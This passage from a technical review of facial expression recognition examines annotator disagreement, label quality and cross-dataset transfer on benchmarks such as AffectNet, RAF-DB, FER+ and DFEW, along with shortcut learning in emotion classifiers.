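Picking from a fixed list is called forced choice. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, traces it to Paul Ekman's experiments of the 1960s, in which people in several countries matched photographs of faces to one of six emotion words. The design suited machine learning because the photograph could serve as the input and the word as the correct output. Psychologists have objected that a short list constrains the answers. AffectNet's annotators could answer "none", whereas RAF-DB's had to pick one of the seven classes.

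### Turning votes into one label

Li and colleagues did not simply count votes. They assumed that annotator $i$ labels image $j$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's reliability and $1/\beta_j$ is the image's difficulty. Their program starts by treating the majority vote as correct and estimates from it how reliable each person is. It then recalculates the likely labels, giving reliable people more weight, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Li and colleagues kept the labels of 285 of the 315 annotators.

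In RAF-DB, an emotion counts as valid for a face if its weighted votes exceed the average over the seven classes. Suppose 40 equally reliable people label a photo of a man reading a bill, 30 as angry and ten as neutral. The average is 40/7, or about 5.7 votes, so both labels are valid. The basic-emotion benchmark includes only the 15,339 of 29,672 images that have a single valid label, so this photo is left out. The 92% scores on RAF-DB therefore measure accuracy on the roughly half of the collection where annotators agreed most.

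FER+ was an attempt to correct FER-2013's labels. Barsoum and colleagues first stopped collecting labels for a photograph as soon as two online workers agreed, but found the quality unsatisfactory. They then collected ten labels for every photograph and used questions with known answers to check the workers. On 10,000 of the images, the majority label from three workers matched the majority label from all ten only 46% of the time. The match rose to about 67% with five workers and more than 80% with seven. These figures look low, and Barsoum and colleagues do not explain how they treated ties, which are common when three people choose from eight emotions.

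Scores on the relabelled photographs were higher from the start. Barsoum and colleagues' network reached 83.9% when they trained it on the majority labels. In the same year, Albanie and Vedaldi's *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reported 72.9% on the old labels with a network of the same family, even though theirs was pre-trained on faces. Some of the gain on FER+ can come from dropping images. Annotators could also answer "unknown" or "not a face", and *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) excluded every image for which one of those answers got the most votes.

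| Dataset | People per image | Options | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER-2013 | Reviewers checked the search result | Keep or reject | Rejected images left the dataset |
| FER+ | 10 | 8 emotion classes, "unknown", "not a face" | Most votes wins; vote shares also available |
| RAF-DB | About 40 | 7 emotion classes | Weighted votes; contested faces left out of the basic benchmark |
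| AffectNet | 1 | 8 emotion classes, "none", "uncertain", "non-face" | None visible, since nobody else labelled the image |

### The 60.7% figure

Mollahosseini and colleagues measured agreement on AffectNet by having two annotators label the same 36,000 images. Neither annotator knew the search term used to find each image or the other's answer. They chose the same option for 60.7% of the images.

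Agreement depended heavily on the emotion. When one annotator chose "happy", the other agreed 80% of the time, compared with 51% for "neutral" and only 10% for "none". When one chose fear, the other chose surprise 15% of the time, and when one chose disgust, the other chose anger 13% of the time. The annotators agreed more on valence, or how positive a face looked, than on arousal, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.57.

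The images that two annotators labelled became AffectNet's test set. *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021) notes that this set is not public. Published scores therefore come from the validation set, where each face has one annotator's label, so they measure how often a model agrees with the one person who labelled each face.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

A short calculation shows that a network can legitimately score above the 60.7% agreement rate on such labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the mistaken belief that it cannot in research papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

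Suppose each face has a consensus label, meaning the one that most annotators would choose. Each annotator gives that label with probability $a$, and spreads any errors evenly over the other $k-1$ options. Two annotators agree if both give the consensus label, which has probability $a^2$, or if both make the same error. Their rate of agreement $A$ is therefore

$$A = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{k-1}$$

With an agreement rate of $A = 0.607$ and AffectNet's eleven options, the probability $a$ that an annotator gives the consensus label is about 0.78. Cases where two annotators make the same error contribute only half a percentage point of the agreement. A model that always predicted the consensus label would therefore score about 78% against a single annotator's labels.

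The formula assumes that annotators judge independently and are equally accurate, that all faces are equally hard, and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. AffectNet breaks at least the last two assumptions, and correcting for either lowers the estimate. If every error on a face went to the same wrong label, $a$ would be 73%. If half of the faces were obvious to every annotator and the other half were all equally hard, average accuracy would be 71%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a more general limit. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, their average accuracy cannot exceed roughly the square root of their agreement. The square root of 0.607 is 0.78, so 78% is best read as an upper estimate.

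Agreement between annotators also sets a lower limit on the best possible model's score. Suppose 70% of annotators would call the bill reader angry and 30% neutral. Two annotators drawn at random agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, but a model that answers "angry" matches a random annotator 70% of the time. The most popular answer always matches a random annotator at least as often as a second random annotator does. The best possible model would therefore score somewhere between 60.7%, the rate at which two annotators agree, and 78%.

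Richie and colleagues showed the same effect in simulations. Two artificial annotators sorted examples into two classes with a good deal of randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new examples, the average F1 score was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The model scored higher because it had learned the pattern behind the labels without the randomness. It scored lower only when the researchers hid information from it that mattered enough to the annotators' decisions. The same could happen to a network that sees only a tight crop of a face if the annotators saw more of the photograph.

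These percentages are not directly comparable to benchmark scores, because the annotators had eleven options and the benchmark has seven or eight. Mollahosseini and colleagues' breakdown by class allows a rough correction. When both annotators chose one of the eight emotion classes, they agreed about 72% of the time, with each class weighted equally as in the benchmark. The formula then gives an $a$ of about 0.85. The 72% falls to 66% if we include the faces for which the second annotator chose "none", "uncertain" or "non-face" and count them as mismatches.

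The best eight-class networks score about 65% on AffectNet. A second annotator scores close to that on the stricter count, and a model that always chose the consensus label would score about 20 points higher. Disagreement among annotators therefore explains only part of the networks' errors.

### What it means to beat a human annotator

Networks passed the human scores on FER-2013 years ago. Ian Goodfellow measured human accuracy at 65%, plus or minus 5, in a small experiment. Albanie and Vedaldi later ran a larger one with 500 of the test faces. They showed annotators a running score and a leaderboard to keep them motivated, but accuracy still averaged only 58.2% and varied widely between annotators.

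*Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports that most published methods beat an "estimated human performance" of about 65.5%. That number may be a mistake, since Goodfellow and colleagues' baseline networks scored 65.5% as a voting ensemble.

Whatever the exact figure, the comparison has the same flaw as the early one on JAFFE, because the networks had trained on the dataset's labels and the people had not. Suppose that searches for "sad" return many pouting children whom most viewers would call angry. A network can learn to label a pout "sad", while people seeing the pictures for the first time will keep having their answers marked wrong. A network that beats people on this test predicts the dataset's labels better than they do. It could do so by ignoring random errors, which is a real improvement, or by learning the dataset's labelling habits, which would not help elsewhere.

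For *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) asked 13 people to relabel 800 AffectNet images, 100 from each class. Only 17% of their votes matched the original labels, barely above the 12.5% expected from random guessing. A trained annotator had picked the images because they were confusing, so the result is weak evidence of AffectNet's overall error rate. The 13 people also chose "neutral" and "happy" far more often than the original annotators had, and chose contempt, fear, sadness and disgust less often.

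Kim and Wallraven then compared the mix of answers from several networks with the mix from the 13 people. The closest match came from a lightly trained network that scored 53.5% on AffectNet's own labels. A more fully trained network scored 59.3% on those labels, but its mix of answers was less like that of the 13 people. This fits the idea that extra training partly teaches a network the habits of AffectNet's annotators, but the evidence is weak because it compares only totals over eight classes.

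### Mistakes or different readings

In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) tested whether minority votes carry information or come only from carelessness, which better quality control would remove. They used the video benchmark DFEW, which keeps all ten votes for each clip. Their main model was Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that takes in images and text.

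Without training on DFEW, the model often disagreed with the majority label. On clips where the voters had disagreed, 61.7% of these wrong answers matched at least one minority vote. Some matches would occur anyway, because models and people tend to confuse the same pairs of emotions. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes, and the match rate fell to 43.1%. After the model was trained on DFEW's labels, the gap was wider, with a match rate of 69.5% before shuffling and 41.5% after.

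A model cannot predict an annotator's accidental click from the clip, so many minority votes must reflect something visible in the face or the scene. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), which had experts label AI-generated faces, also attributes most disagreement to ambiguous images rather than annotator error.

Over the whole DFEW test set, the trained model gave the majority label for 75.4% of clips and a minority label for 15.7%. For the other 8.9%, it gave an answer that no voter had chosen, or no usable answer. Counting every minority label as correct would be too generous, since a single vote can be a mistake. When Pandey and colleagues required at least two votes for the model's answer, the share of its errors that matched human votes fell from about 70% to about 44%. Ambiguity doesn't explain all the failures, since the model's mean class recall was only 82% even on unanimous clips, compared with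 52% on clips where six of ten voters agreed.

### Training on uncertain labels

One response to annotator disagreement is to train on the share of votes each emotion received, as Barsoum and colleagues did. They compared this method with three others, using five training runs for each.

| Training target | Average accuracy on FER+ |
|---|---|
| The majority label | 83.9% |
| Any emotion with more than 30% of the votes | 84.0% |
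| The full vote shares | 84.7% |
| One label drawn at random from the votes on each pass | 85.0% |

The last two methods are closely related, because random draws average out to the vote shares over many passes. They beat the majority label by 0.9 and 1.1 points, though the paper's text gives both gains as more than one point. The test labels were majorities of ten votes, which makes them cleaner than FER-2013's. But they came from the same labelling effort as the training labels, so a network could also score higher by fitting those workers' habits more closely.

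AffectNet has no annotator votes to train on, so *AffectNet+* (2024) uses classifiers to give each image eight separate probability scores. It compares these scores with the annotator's label to sort the images into easy, challenging and difficult sets. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) also generates emotion distributions automatically, and compares a sample with the judgements of people who set a slider for each emotion. This comparison matters because a classifier trained on AffectNet's labels can pass their biases on to the new scores. Even where real votes exist, researchers mostly reduce them to single labels, according to *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026).

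Another approach keeps the single labels but gives doubtful images less influence by multiplying each image's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2, a photograph that would have added 4.6 to the loss adds 0.92. This helps if the label is wrong. But a network may also assign a low probability to a correct label because the emotion is rare, and it then learns even less about emotions such as fear or disgust.

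Developers often test such methods by switching a known share of the training labels at random. They can then check the results against the original labels, which are cleaner, but random switches imitate human disagreement poorly because annotators disagree mostly over pairs such as fear and surprise. The methods would probably help most on datasets with many plain mistakes, and least on RAF-DB's benchmark, which already leaves out the contested faces.

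A system can also estimate its uncertainty and leave some clips unlabelled. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, whose network learns from DFEW's vote counts to predict how strongly people will disagree about a new clip. It uses the prediction to decide when to withhold an answer. Pandey and colleagues' own results suggest that this could raise their trained model's mean class recall from 66% to 82% at most, if the model could identify the unanimous clips perfectly and answered only those. It would then give no answer for 73% of the test set.

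A network may score higher because it recognises emotion better or because it has learned its annotators' habits. To tell which, researchers need test labels from people who did not label the training data. In *Multi-dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, Bryant, Deng and colleagues (2022) collected such labels for 1,000 ExpW photographs, with several expressions per photograph and an intensity for each expression, and used them to test four publicly available algorithms. Running the same test on two copies of one network, one trained on majority labels and the other on vote shares, would show whether the one-point gain on FER+ remains when different people label the test photographs.

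## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

Testing a network on a second dataset is an easy way to compare its answers with labels from people who did not label its training data. The network's accuracy on the second dataset, called cross-dataset accuracy, is usually well below its within-dataset accuracy, which is measured on unseen images from the dataset it was trained on. The drop comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. Because the two datasets have different photographs, mixes of emotions and annotators, a low score alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

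### Three networks on three datasets

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three networks separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, then tested each trained network on all three datasets. The networks were POSTER++; DAN, which directs four attention modules to different parts of the face; and DMUE, whose training method allows for ambiguous labels. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, in percent.

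| Network | Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 67 / 67 | 75 / 63 | 54 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 49 / 47 | 92 / 87 | 52 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | ExpW | 42 / 36 | 77 / 59 | 73 / 50 |
| DAN | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 65 / 53 | 46 / 34 |
| DAN | RAF-DB | 40 / 39 | 76 / 68 | 37 / 28 |
| DAN | ExpW | 44 / 43 | 65 / 52 | 60 / 44 |
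| DMUE | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 62 / 53 | 39 / 31 |
| DMUE | RAF-DB | 45 / 44 | 80 / 73 | 47 / 35 |
| DMUE | ExpW | 48 / 46 | 75 / 60 | 65 / 49 |

POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB scored 92% on that dataset, 49% on AffectNet and 52% on ExpW. In all 18 cross-dataset tests, the network scored lower than the same design trained on the dataset used for the test, by 5 to 26 points and by 17 on average.

The retraining worked for POSTER++, which matches its published scores on RAF-DB and AffectNet, but not for the other two networks. *Distract Your Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reported 89.70% for DAN on RAF-DB, while the retrained version got 76%. Even the plain image network that DAN builds on scored 86.25% in that paper's tests. For DMUE, *Dive into Ambiguity* (2021) reported 88.76% or 89.42%, depending on the backbone, while the retrained version got 80%. That is about what DMUE scored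 (79.41%) after its developers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the training faces.

Jamróz and colleagues call the differences from the original papers "overall negligible", which is hard to accept for gaps of 9 and 14 points. They adapted the public code to their hardware, most often by changing the batch size, and this may have spoiled the training. Their DAN and DMUE results therefore can't show how well those designs transfer, or be used to rank the three networks. These results probably also make the average shortfall look too small, because a badly trained network has less accuracy to lose. On RAF-DB, DAN's accuracy is 11 points lower when it is trained on another dataset, while POSTER++'s is 15 to 17 points lower. Two of the averages in the paper are also wrong. DAN's mean within-dataset accuracy is 66%, not 60%, and DMUE's mean macro-F1 is 61%, not 58%.

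The ExpW column is also doubtful because Georgiou and colleagues list a score of 67.45% on ExpW for an ordinary network, ResNet-50, trained on RAF-DB. That is 15 points more than POSTER++ scored after the same training. ExpW has no official test portion, so the two experiments may well have used different images. The POSTER++ results for RAF-DB and AffectNet are more reliable, because another leading network, S2D, scores almost the same on both.

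### How much of the drop comes from a harder test

POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB scores 43 points lower on AffectNet than on RAF-DB. A POSTER++ trained on AffectNet gets only 67% on the AffectNet test, 25 points below the RAF-DB score, so those 25 points reflect a harder test. The other 18 are the transfer gap, which is the difference in accuracy on the same test faces between a network trained on that dataset and one trained on another.

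POSTER++ trained on AffectNet scores higher on RAF-DB (75%) than on AffectNet itself (67%), although Jamróz and colleagues write that every model declined on unfamiliar datasets. There is still a transfer gap of 17 points, because POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB gets 92% on RAF-DB.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2023), which introduced S2D, reports the same pattern. It also controls for training set size by using a sample of AffectNet with the same number of training faces as RAF-DB.

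| S2D trained on | Training faces | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 12,271 | 92.21% | 47.57% | 77.35% |
| AffectNet, small sample | 12,271 | 69.13% | 61.40% | 62.08% |
| AffectNet, 7 classes | 283,901 | 76.16% | 66.42% | 64.32% |

The paper concludes that the AffectNet-trained network seems more robust, because it gains almost ten points on RAF-DB while the RAF-DB-trained network loses almost 45 on AffectNet. But this compares scores on tests of unequal difficulty. With training sets of equal size, the RAF-DB network scores 77% of what the AffectNet network scores on AffectNet (47.57 against 61.40), and the AffectNet network scores 75% of what the RAF-DB network scores on RAF-DB (69.13 against 92.21). By this measure, the two networks are about equally robust. Only about 14 of the 45 points that the RAF-DB network loses on AffectNet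 come from learning from a different dataset of the same size.

Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from the test sets, because AffectNet's test set has noisier labels and a larger share of rare emotions. The rest comes from the amount of training data. Training on all of AffectNet, which has 23 times as many faces as the small sample, raises the score on RAF-DB by seven points.

Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, turned this kind of adjustment into a set of measures for comparing datasets. They assembled 24 datasets and used two image networks, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Let $CS(a,b)$ be the networks' average F1 score after training on dataset $a$ and testing on dataset $b$. Local Similarity is $CS(b,b)$, which shows how easy a dataset is to learn. Paired Similarity divides a cross-dataset score by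 it:

$$PS(a,b)=\frac{CS(a,b)}{CS(b,b)}$$

For the macro-F1 scores of POSTER++ alone, the formula gives 0.70 from RAF-DB to AffectNet and 0.72 in the other direction, which again is nearly symmetric. The results for ExpW and AffectNet are less symmetric, at 0.54 from ExpW to AffectNet and 0.78 in the other direction. POSTER++ trained on ExpW labels too many AffectNet faces neutral, and it does worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest emotions in ExpW.

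Their third measure, Global Similarity, is the average of $CS(a,b)$ over all the other datasets $b$:

$$GS(a)=\frac{1}{|D|-1}\sum_{b\neq a}CS(a,b)$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of datasets. By this kind of measure, Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that large web collections such as AffectNet and FER-2013 produce the networks that generalise best, despite their noisy labels. The measure favours difficult datasets, because the average for a network trained on AffectNet leaves out the AffectNet test. This bias is small with 24 datasets but large with only three. In a three-dataset comparison, POSTER++ averages a macro-F1 of 51% on the other two datasets after training on AffectNet and 43% after training on RAF-DB, but its average Paired Similarity is almost the same (0.75 and 0.74).

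### Twelve datasets and three commercial products

Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021), in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, found 34 earlier cross-dataset papers, only nine of which used five or more datasets. Published cross-dataset accuracies on CK+ alone ranged from 38.6% to 93.5%, so results on a single test dataset could support very different conclusions about how well the technology transfers.

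Suresh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pre-trained to recognise people, on each of six laboratory datasets and six in-the-wild ones. They tested each network on the other eleven datasets, which made 132 pairings, and averaged five training runs for each. Mean accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 76.4% when the training and test faces came from the same dataset. Guessing at random among seven classes would give 14.3%.

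Training on eleven datasets together and testing on the twelfth raised the mean to 65.6%, still 10.8 points below the within-dataset figure. The results ranged from 34.6% on GEMEP, a set of acted video clips, to 88.6% on CK+.

Two small datasets account for most of the 10.8-point average gap. The gap is 48.5 points on GEMEP and 39.1 on JAFFE, and without them the average falls to about four points. GEMEP's test portion had 27 images and JAFFE's had 22. Both datasets show only ten people, and Suresh and colleagues made their own splits but did not report keeping each person's images in one part. They took a still from each GEMEP clip about every half second, so frames of the same performance could appear in both training and testing. That would inflate the within-dataset scores and widen the gap. JAFFE's labels are also unusual because they record the requested poses.

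The twelve-dataset study also makes it possible to check whether newer networks transfer better than older ones.

| Network | AffectNet test, trained on AffectNet | AffectNet test, trained on RAF-DB | RAF-DB test, trained on RAF-DB | RAF-DB test, trained on AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 45.3% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| S2D | 66.4% | 47.6% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| POSTER++ | 67% | 49% | 92% | 75% |

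When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two newer networks score about 11 points higher than ResNet-50 on AffectNet and seven points higher on RAF-DB. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, they score only two to four points higher than ResNet-50 on AffectNet, and four or five points lower on RAF-DB. This suggests that much of the progress on these benchmarks is specific to each benchmark. However, the comparison is not controlled. Suresh and colleagues aligned every face by the eyes and converted every picture to grey, which removes some differences between datasets and may have helped their ResNet-50.

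They also ran the test images through three commercial products: Amazon Rekognition, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, and Microsoft Azure. On average, the products scored roughly 25 points below the within-dataset results. The mean gap was 30 points for Rekognition, 25 for Face++ and 17 for Azure, though Azure scored six points above the within-dataset result on one dataset.

Some of the shortfall has little to do with recognising emotion. Rekognition had no "neutral" option, so it could not correctly label neutral faces, which made up 41% of the test images from Aff-Wild2, a dataset of online videos. Face++ found no face in 67.9% of FER-2013's test images, and the researchers could not establish why. Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022, before the study was finished, so a later revision of the paper gives Azure results for only seven datasets. The companies' training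 data is unknown, so the products may have been trained on some of the test datasets.

### Images, emotion frequencies and labelling habits

The photographs in two datasets can differ in lighting, sharpness, camera angle, the people shown and the strength of their expressions. FER+, for example, consists of greyscale images 48 pixels wide. Researchers can isolate the effect of one difference, such as blur, by altering only that property and keeping the faces and labels the same.

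S2D offers a less direct test of how much unfamiliar images matter. Two versions were trained on RAF-DB, one after learning to fill in hidden patches of general photographs and the other after doing the same with AffectNet's pictures, without any emotion labels. Starting from AffectNet's pictures raised accuracy by 7 points on RAF-DB and by 14.5 on FER+. On AffectNet itself, whose pictures the network had already seen, accuracy rose only from 46.83% to 47.57%. If unfamiliar images were the main obstacle, AffectNet should have had one of the largest gains. The result suggests that the main obstacle is instead AffectNet's labels or its mix of emotions, although filling in patches may not teach a network the image differences that matter for emotion.

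Emotion frequencies can change accuracy even when a network recognises each emotion exactly as well as before. Suppose it gets 95% of happy faces right and 60% of all others. If 40% of the test faces are happy, its accuracy is

$$0.40\times0.95+0.60\times0.60=74\%$$

If only 10% are happy, its accuracy is

$$0.10\times0.95+0.90\times0.60=63.5\%$$

Real datasets differ by more than this in their share of happy faces. In the training portions that Suresh and colleagues used, happy faces made up 14% of KDEF, a laboratory dataset, and 67% of EmotioNet, a dataset of images from the web. With those shares, the same imaginary network would score 65% on KDEF and 83% on EmotioNet.

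The test set's mix of emotions explains about six of the 43 points that POSTER++ loses when it is tested on AffectNet instead of RAF-DB. Measuring mean class recall or using a balanced test set removes this effect.

The mix in the training data has an effect too, because a network learns to favour common answers. Let $s_k$ be the share of emotion $k$ in the training data, $t_k$ its share in the test data and $q_k$ the network's probability for it. Bayes' rule gives a corrected probability:

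$$q'_k=\frac{q_k\,t_k/s_k}{\sum_j q_j\,t_j/s_j}$$

Suppose a network trained on RAF-DB gives a startled face an 80% probability of surprise and a 20% probability of fear. In RAF-DB's training data, 10.5% of faces are surprised and 2.3% are fearful, while in AffectNet's test set each emotion makes up one face in seven. Dividing each probability by that emotion's share of the training data gives 7.6 for surprise and 8.7 for fear, so the corrected answer is fear, by 53% to 47%. Surprise and fear are among the emotions that POSTER++ confuses most when it is trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet.

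The correction requires no retraining, but it uses the proportion of each emotion in the test set, which must be known. It also assumes that fearful faces look alike in both datasets and that both sets of annotators mean the same thing by "fear". If the correction restored most of the lost accuracy, the difference in emotion frequencies would be the main cause of the loss.

Labelling habits are easiest to study when two groups have labelled the same pictures, as with FER-2013 and FER+. On FER-2013's original labels, training on AffectNet works slightly better than training on RAF-DB. Suresh and colleagues got 57.7% and 54.6% respectively, and Georgiou and colleagues list 50.29% and 48.68% for another network, SPWFA-SE. The order reverses on the FER+ labels, where S2D gets 64.32% after training on AffectNet and 77.35% after training on RAF-DB. The photographs are essentially the same, so the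 labels are the most likely reason for the reversal. RAF-DB and FER+ both combine many people's votes, and *From Static to Dynamic* also suggests that similar annotation methods explain why RAF-DB transfers well to FER+.

These figures come from different networks, which leaves some doubt. Scoring one trained network against both sets of labels would remove that doubt for FER-2013. For RAF-DB and AffectNet, one group of annotators would have to relabel a sample of each. If the transfer gap shrank on the new labels, labelling habits would account for the reduction.

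### Attempts to close the gap

Researchers have tried to improve transfer with more varied training data, with adaptation to the new images and with larger pre-trained models.

| Change | Training and test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Use of the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more training datasets | AffectNet, then AffectNet plus ten others; tested on eleven datasets in turn | 63.9% | 67.1% | None |
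| Adaptation (AGRA) | RAF-DB; tested on five datasets | 58.79% | 66.13% | Unlabelled images |
| Pre-training on faces instead of general photographs (S2D) | RAF-DB; tested on FER+ | 62.82% | 77.35% | None |
| Emotion-LLaMA instead of CLIP | No DFEW labels; tested on DFEW videos | 20.07% | 59.37% | None of its emotion labels |

The first row is derived from the tables in the twelve-dataset study. Adding ten datasets to AffectNet improves the average by only about three points, probably because AffectNet is much larger than the other ten combined. Suresh and colleagues estimate from all their experiments that training on ten times as many faces adds about 10.2 points on an unseen dataset. The effects of size and variety are hard to separate in that estimate, because the largest datasets were collected from the web and also have more varied pictures.

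Training on several datasets is now normal practice. *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit released in November, uses nine for its expression model, including RAF-DB, AffectNet, ExpW, FER+ and CK+. Its developers kept AffectNet's official validation set for the final evaluation and split the training set to tune the model, which avoids choosing a network by its test score. But training on more datasets leaves fewer on which to test the model with data from a source it has not seen.

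Unsupervised domain adaptation gives a network images from the test dataset without their labels. AGRA does this with adversarial training. An auxiliary classifier tries to tell from the network's internal features which dataset a face came from, and the network learns features that make this difficult while still predicting the emotion labels of the training faces. In the simplest version of the method, the feature layers minimise

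$$L_{\text{emotion}}-\lambda L_{\text{dataset}}$$

where $L_{\text{emotion}}$ is the loss on emotion labels, $L_{\text{dataset}}$ is the auxiliary classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

AGRA raises accuracy by 7.3 points on average, but the gain varies widely between datasets. With a ResNet-50 trained on RAF-DB, accuracy rises by 14 points on CK+ and 11 on JAFFE, the two laboratory datasets. The gain is 6 points on SFEW, a set of film stills, 4.5 on FER-2013 and only 1 on ExpW. This fits the idea that adaptation helps most when the test images look different from the training images, and that something other than appearance limits transfer between web collections.

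The gain on CK+ is also partly due to a weak baseline. The unadapted ResNet-50 scored 71.32%, while Suresh and colleagues got 80.0% from a ResNet-50 trained on RAF-DB. TAN, a 2023 network, got 82.64% from the same training data, and neither used any CK+ images. Ada-CM, which trained with only 4,000 of RAF-DB's labels, reached 85.32%, about the same as AGRA's 85.27%. The researchers may have taken different frames from CK+, but a better network seems able to achieve much of the gain on that dataset without adaptation.

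Adaptation can also lower accuracy when emotions occur at different rates in the two datasets. Suppose 40% of the training faces are happy but only 10% of the new ones are. If the network made its features for the two datasets completely indistinguishable, it would give the same mix of answers for both. A network that labelled its training faces correctly would then call 40% of the new faces happy, and at least 30% of its answers for the new faces would be wrong.

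In the direct comparisons Georgiou and colleagues give, later adaptation methods improve on AGRA only slightly. CGLRL, which also uses unlabelled target images, beats it by 0.45 points on SFEW, 0.35 on FER-2013 and 1.52 on ExpW. *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) also uses labelled RAF-DB faces for training and unlabelled images from the same five test datasets. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026) covers test-time adaptation, which instead adjusts the network on unlabelled images as they arrive in use, so a developer needs no images from the new setting beforehand.

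Other methods train without any target data. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), for example, uses FER+ only to test transfer. This is a stricter test than adaptation, and closer to what a company faces when it sells software to customers whose pictures it will never see.

Pre-training on faces gives the largest gain among the photo results in the table, raising S2D's score on FER+ by 14.5 points. That score is still almost 14 points below the 91.01% S2D reaches when trained on FER+.

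Georgiou and colleagues report that Emotion-LLaMA, a language model with added image and sound inputs, got 59.37% on the video dataset DFEW without training on its labels. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, got 20.07%. Emotion-LLaMA had been trained on other emotional clips, so its lead over CLIP reflects emotion training as well as a different design. The best network trained on DFEW also uses sound and gets 77.51%, about 18 points more than Emotion-LLaMA.

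## Tests of which parts of the image the networks rely on

A network can label a face correctly without using its expression. Photographs with the same emotion label often share other features, such as the people's age, their make-up, the angle of the head, the background or the source website. End-to-end training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a network's reliance on features that accompany the right answer in its data but have no necessary connection with it.

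Suppose many smiling women in a web dataset wear red lipstick because they posed for portraits, while few frowning women do. A network could learn that red lips mean "happy". It would do well on test portraits from the same source but label an unsmiling woman in lipstick happy. If 900 of 1,000 test faces fit the pattern and the network gets 95% of them right, but only 20% of the other 100, its accuracy is still 87.5%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the general point that high average accuracy can coexist with unacceptable accuracy on particular groups.

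Some researchers deliberately build shortcuts into datasets to study them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used celebrity photographs in which an added watermark, or the person's sex, correlated with the label. In ordinary datasets, researchers don't know in advance which shortcuts exist, so they have to look for them indirectly.

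### The person and the film as shortcuts

One likely shortcut is the person's identity. Ning, Salah and Onal Ertugrul (2024), in *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, studied networks that detect action units, the numbered muscle movements. The usual datasets for this task have up to 192,000 images but at most 140 people. The researchers froze a trained network and trained a single added layer to identify the person from the network's internal features. The layer was right 83% of the time, although the network had not been trained to identify people.

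That result shows that the network carried information about identity, but not that it used this information. The researchers then trained networks to discard it, using the adversarial method that AGRA uses to hide a picture's source. The F1 score on people not seen in training rose from 66.6% to 67.1% on one dataset, from 66.2% to 66.8% on another and from 68.7% to 70.1% on a third. Identity became harder to recover, so the small gains suggest that this information had done only limited harm.

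Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, tested the same idea for emotion labels on DFEW, whose clips come from films. The official split lets the same actor and the same film appear in both training and testing. They retrained four networks on two stricter splits, one with no actor in both sets and one with no film in both. In a separate test they shuffled the frames, reversed them or repeated the peak frame.

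| Network | Official split | Actors kept apart | Films kept apart | Average loss with altered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3DFEL | 69.25% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 1.8 points |
| DFER-CLIP | 71.25% | 68.9% | 67.4% | 2.1 points |
| MAE-DFER | 74.43% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 5.4 points |
| S2D | 76.03% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 1.2 points |

Scores fell by two to three points when the training and test sets shared no actors, and by four to five when they shared no films, so familiar actors and films explain a small part of these scores. However, a stricter split removes only the shortcuts specific to one actor or film. If film-makers generally light frightened people from below, for example, the lighting will also predict fear in a new film.

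The last column concerns motion. S2D, the most accurate of the four, lost barely a point of accuracy when the frames were out of order, so it treats a video almost as a set of separate still images. This is not necessarily a shortcut, because a single frame often shows the expression well enough. But taking video as input does not mean that a network follows the movement of a face.

### Covering parts of the face

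Hiding part of the face is a direct way to find out which parts contain evidence of the expression. *Color histogram equalization and fine-tuning to improve expression recognition* (2025) did this with FePh, a dataset of expressions from sign-language video. Mean class recall was 83.8% with the whole face, 77.9% with only the upper half and 79.6% with only the lower half.

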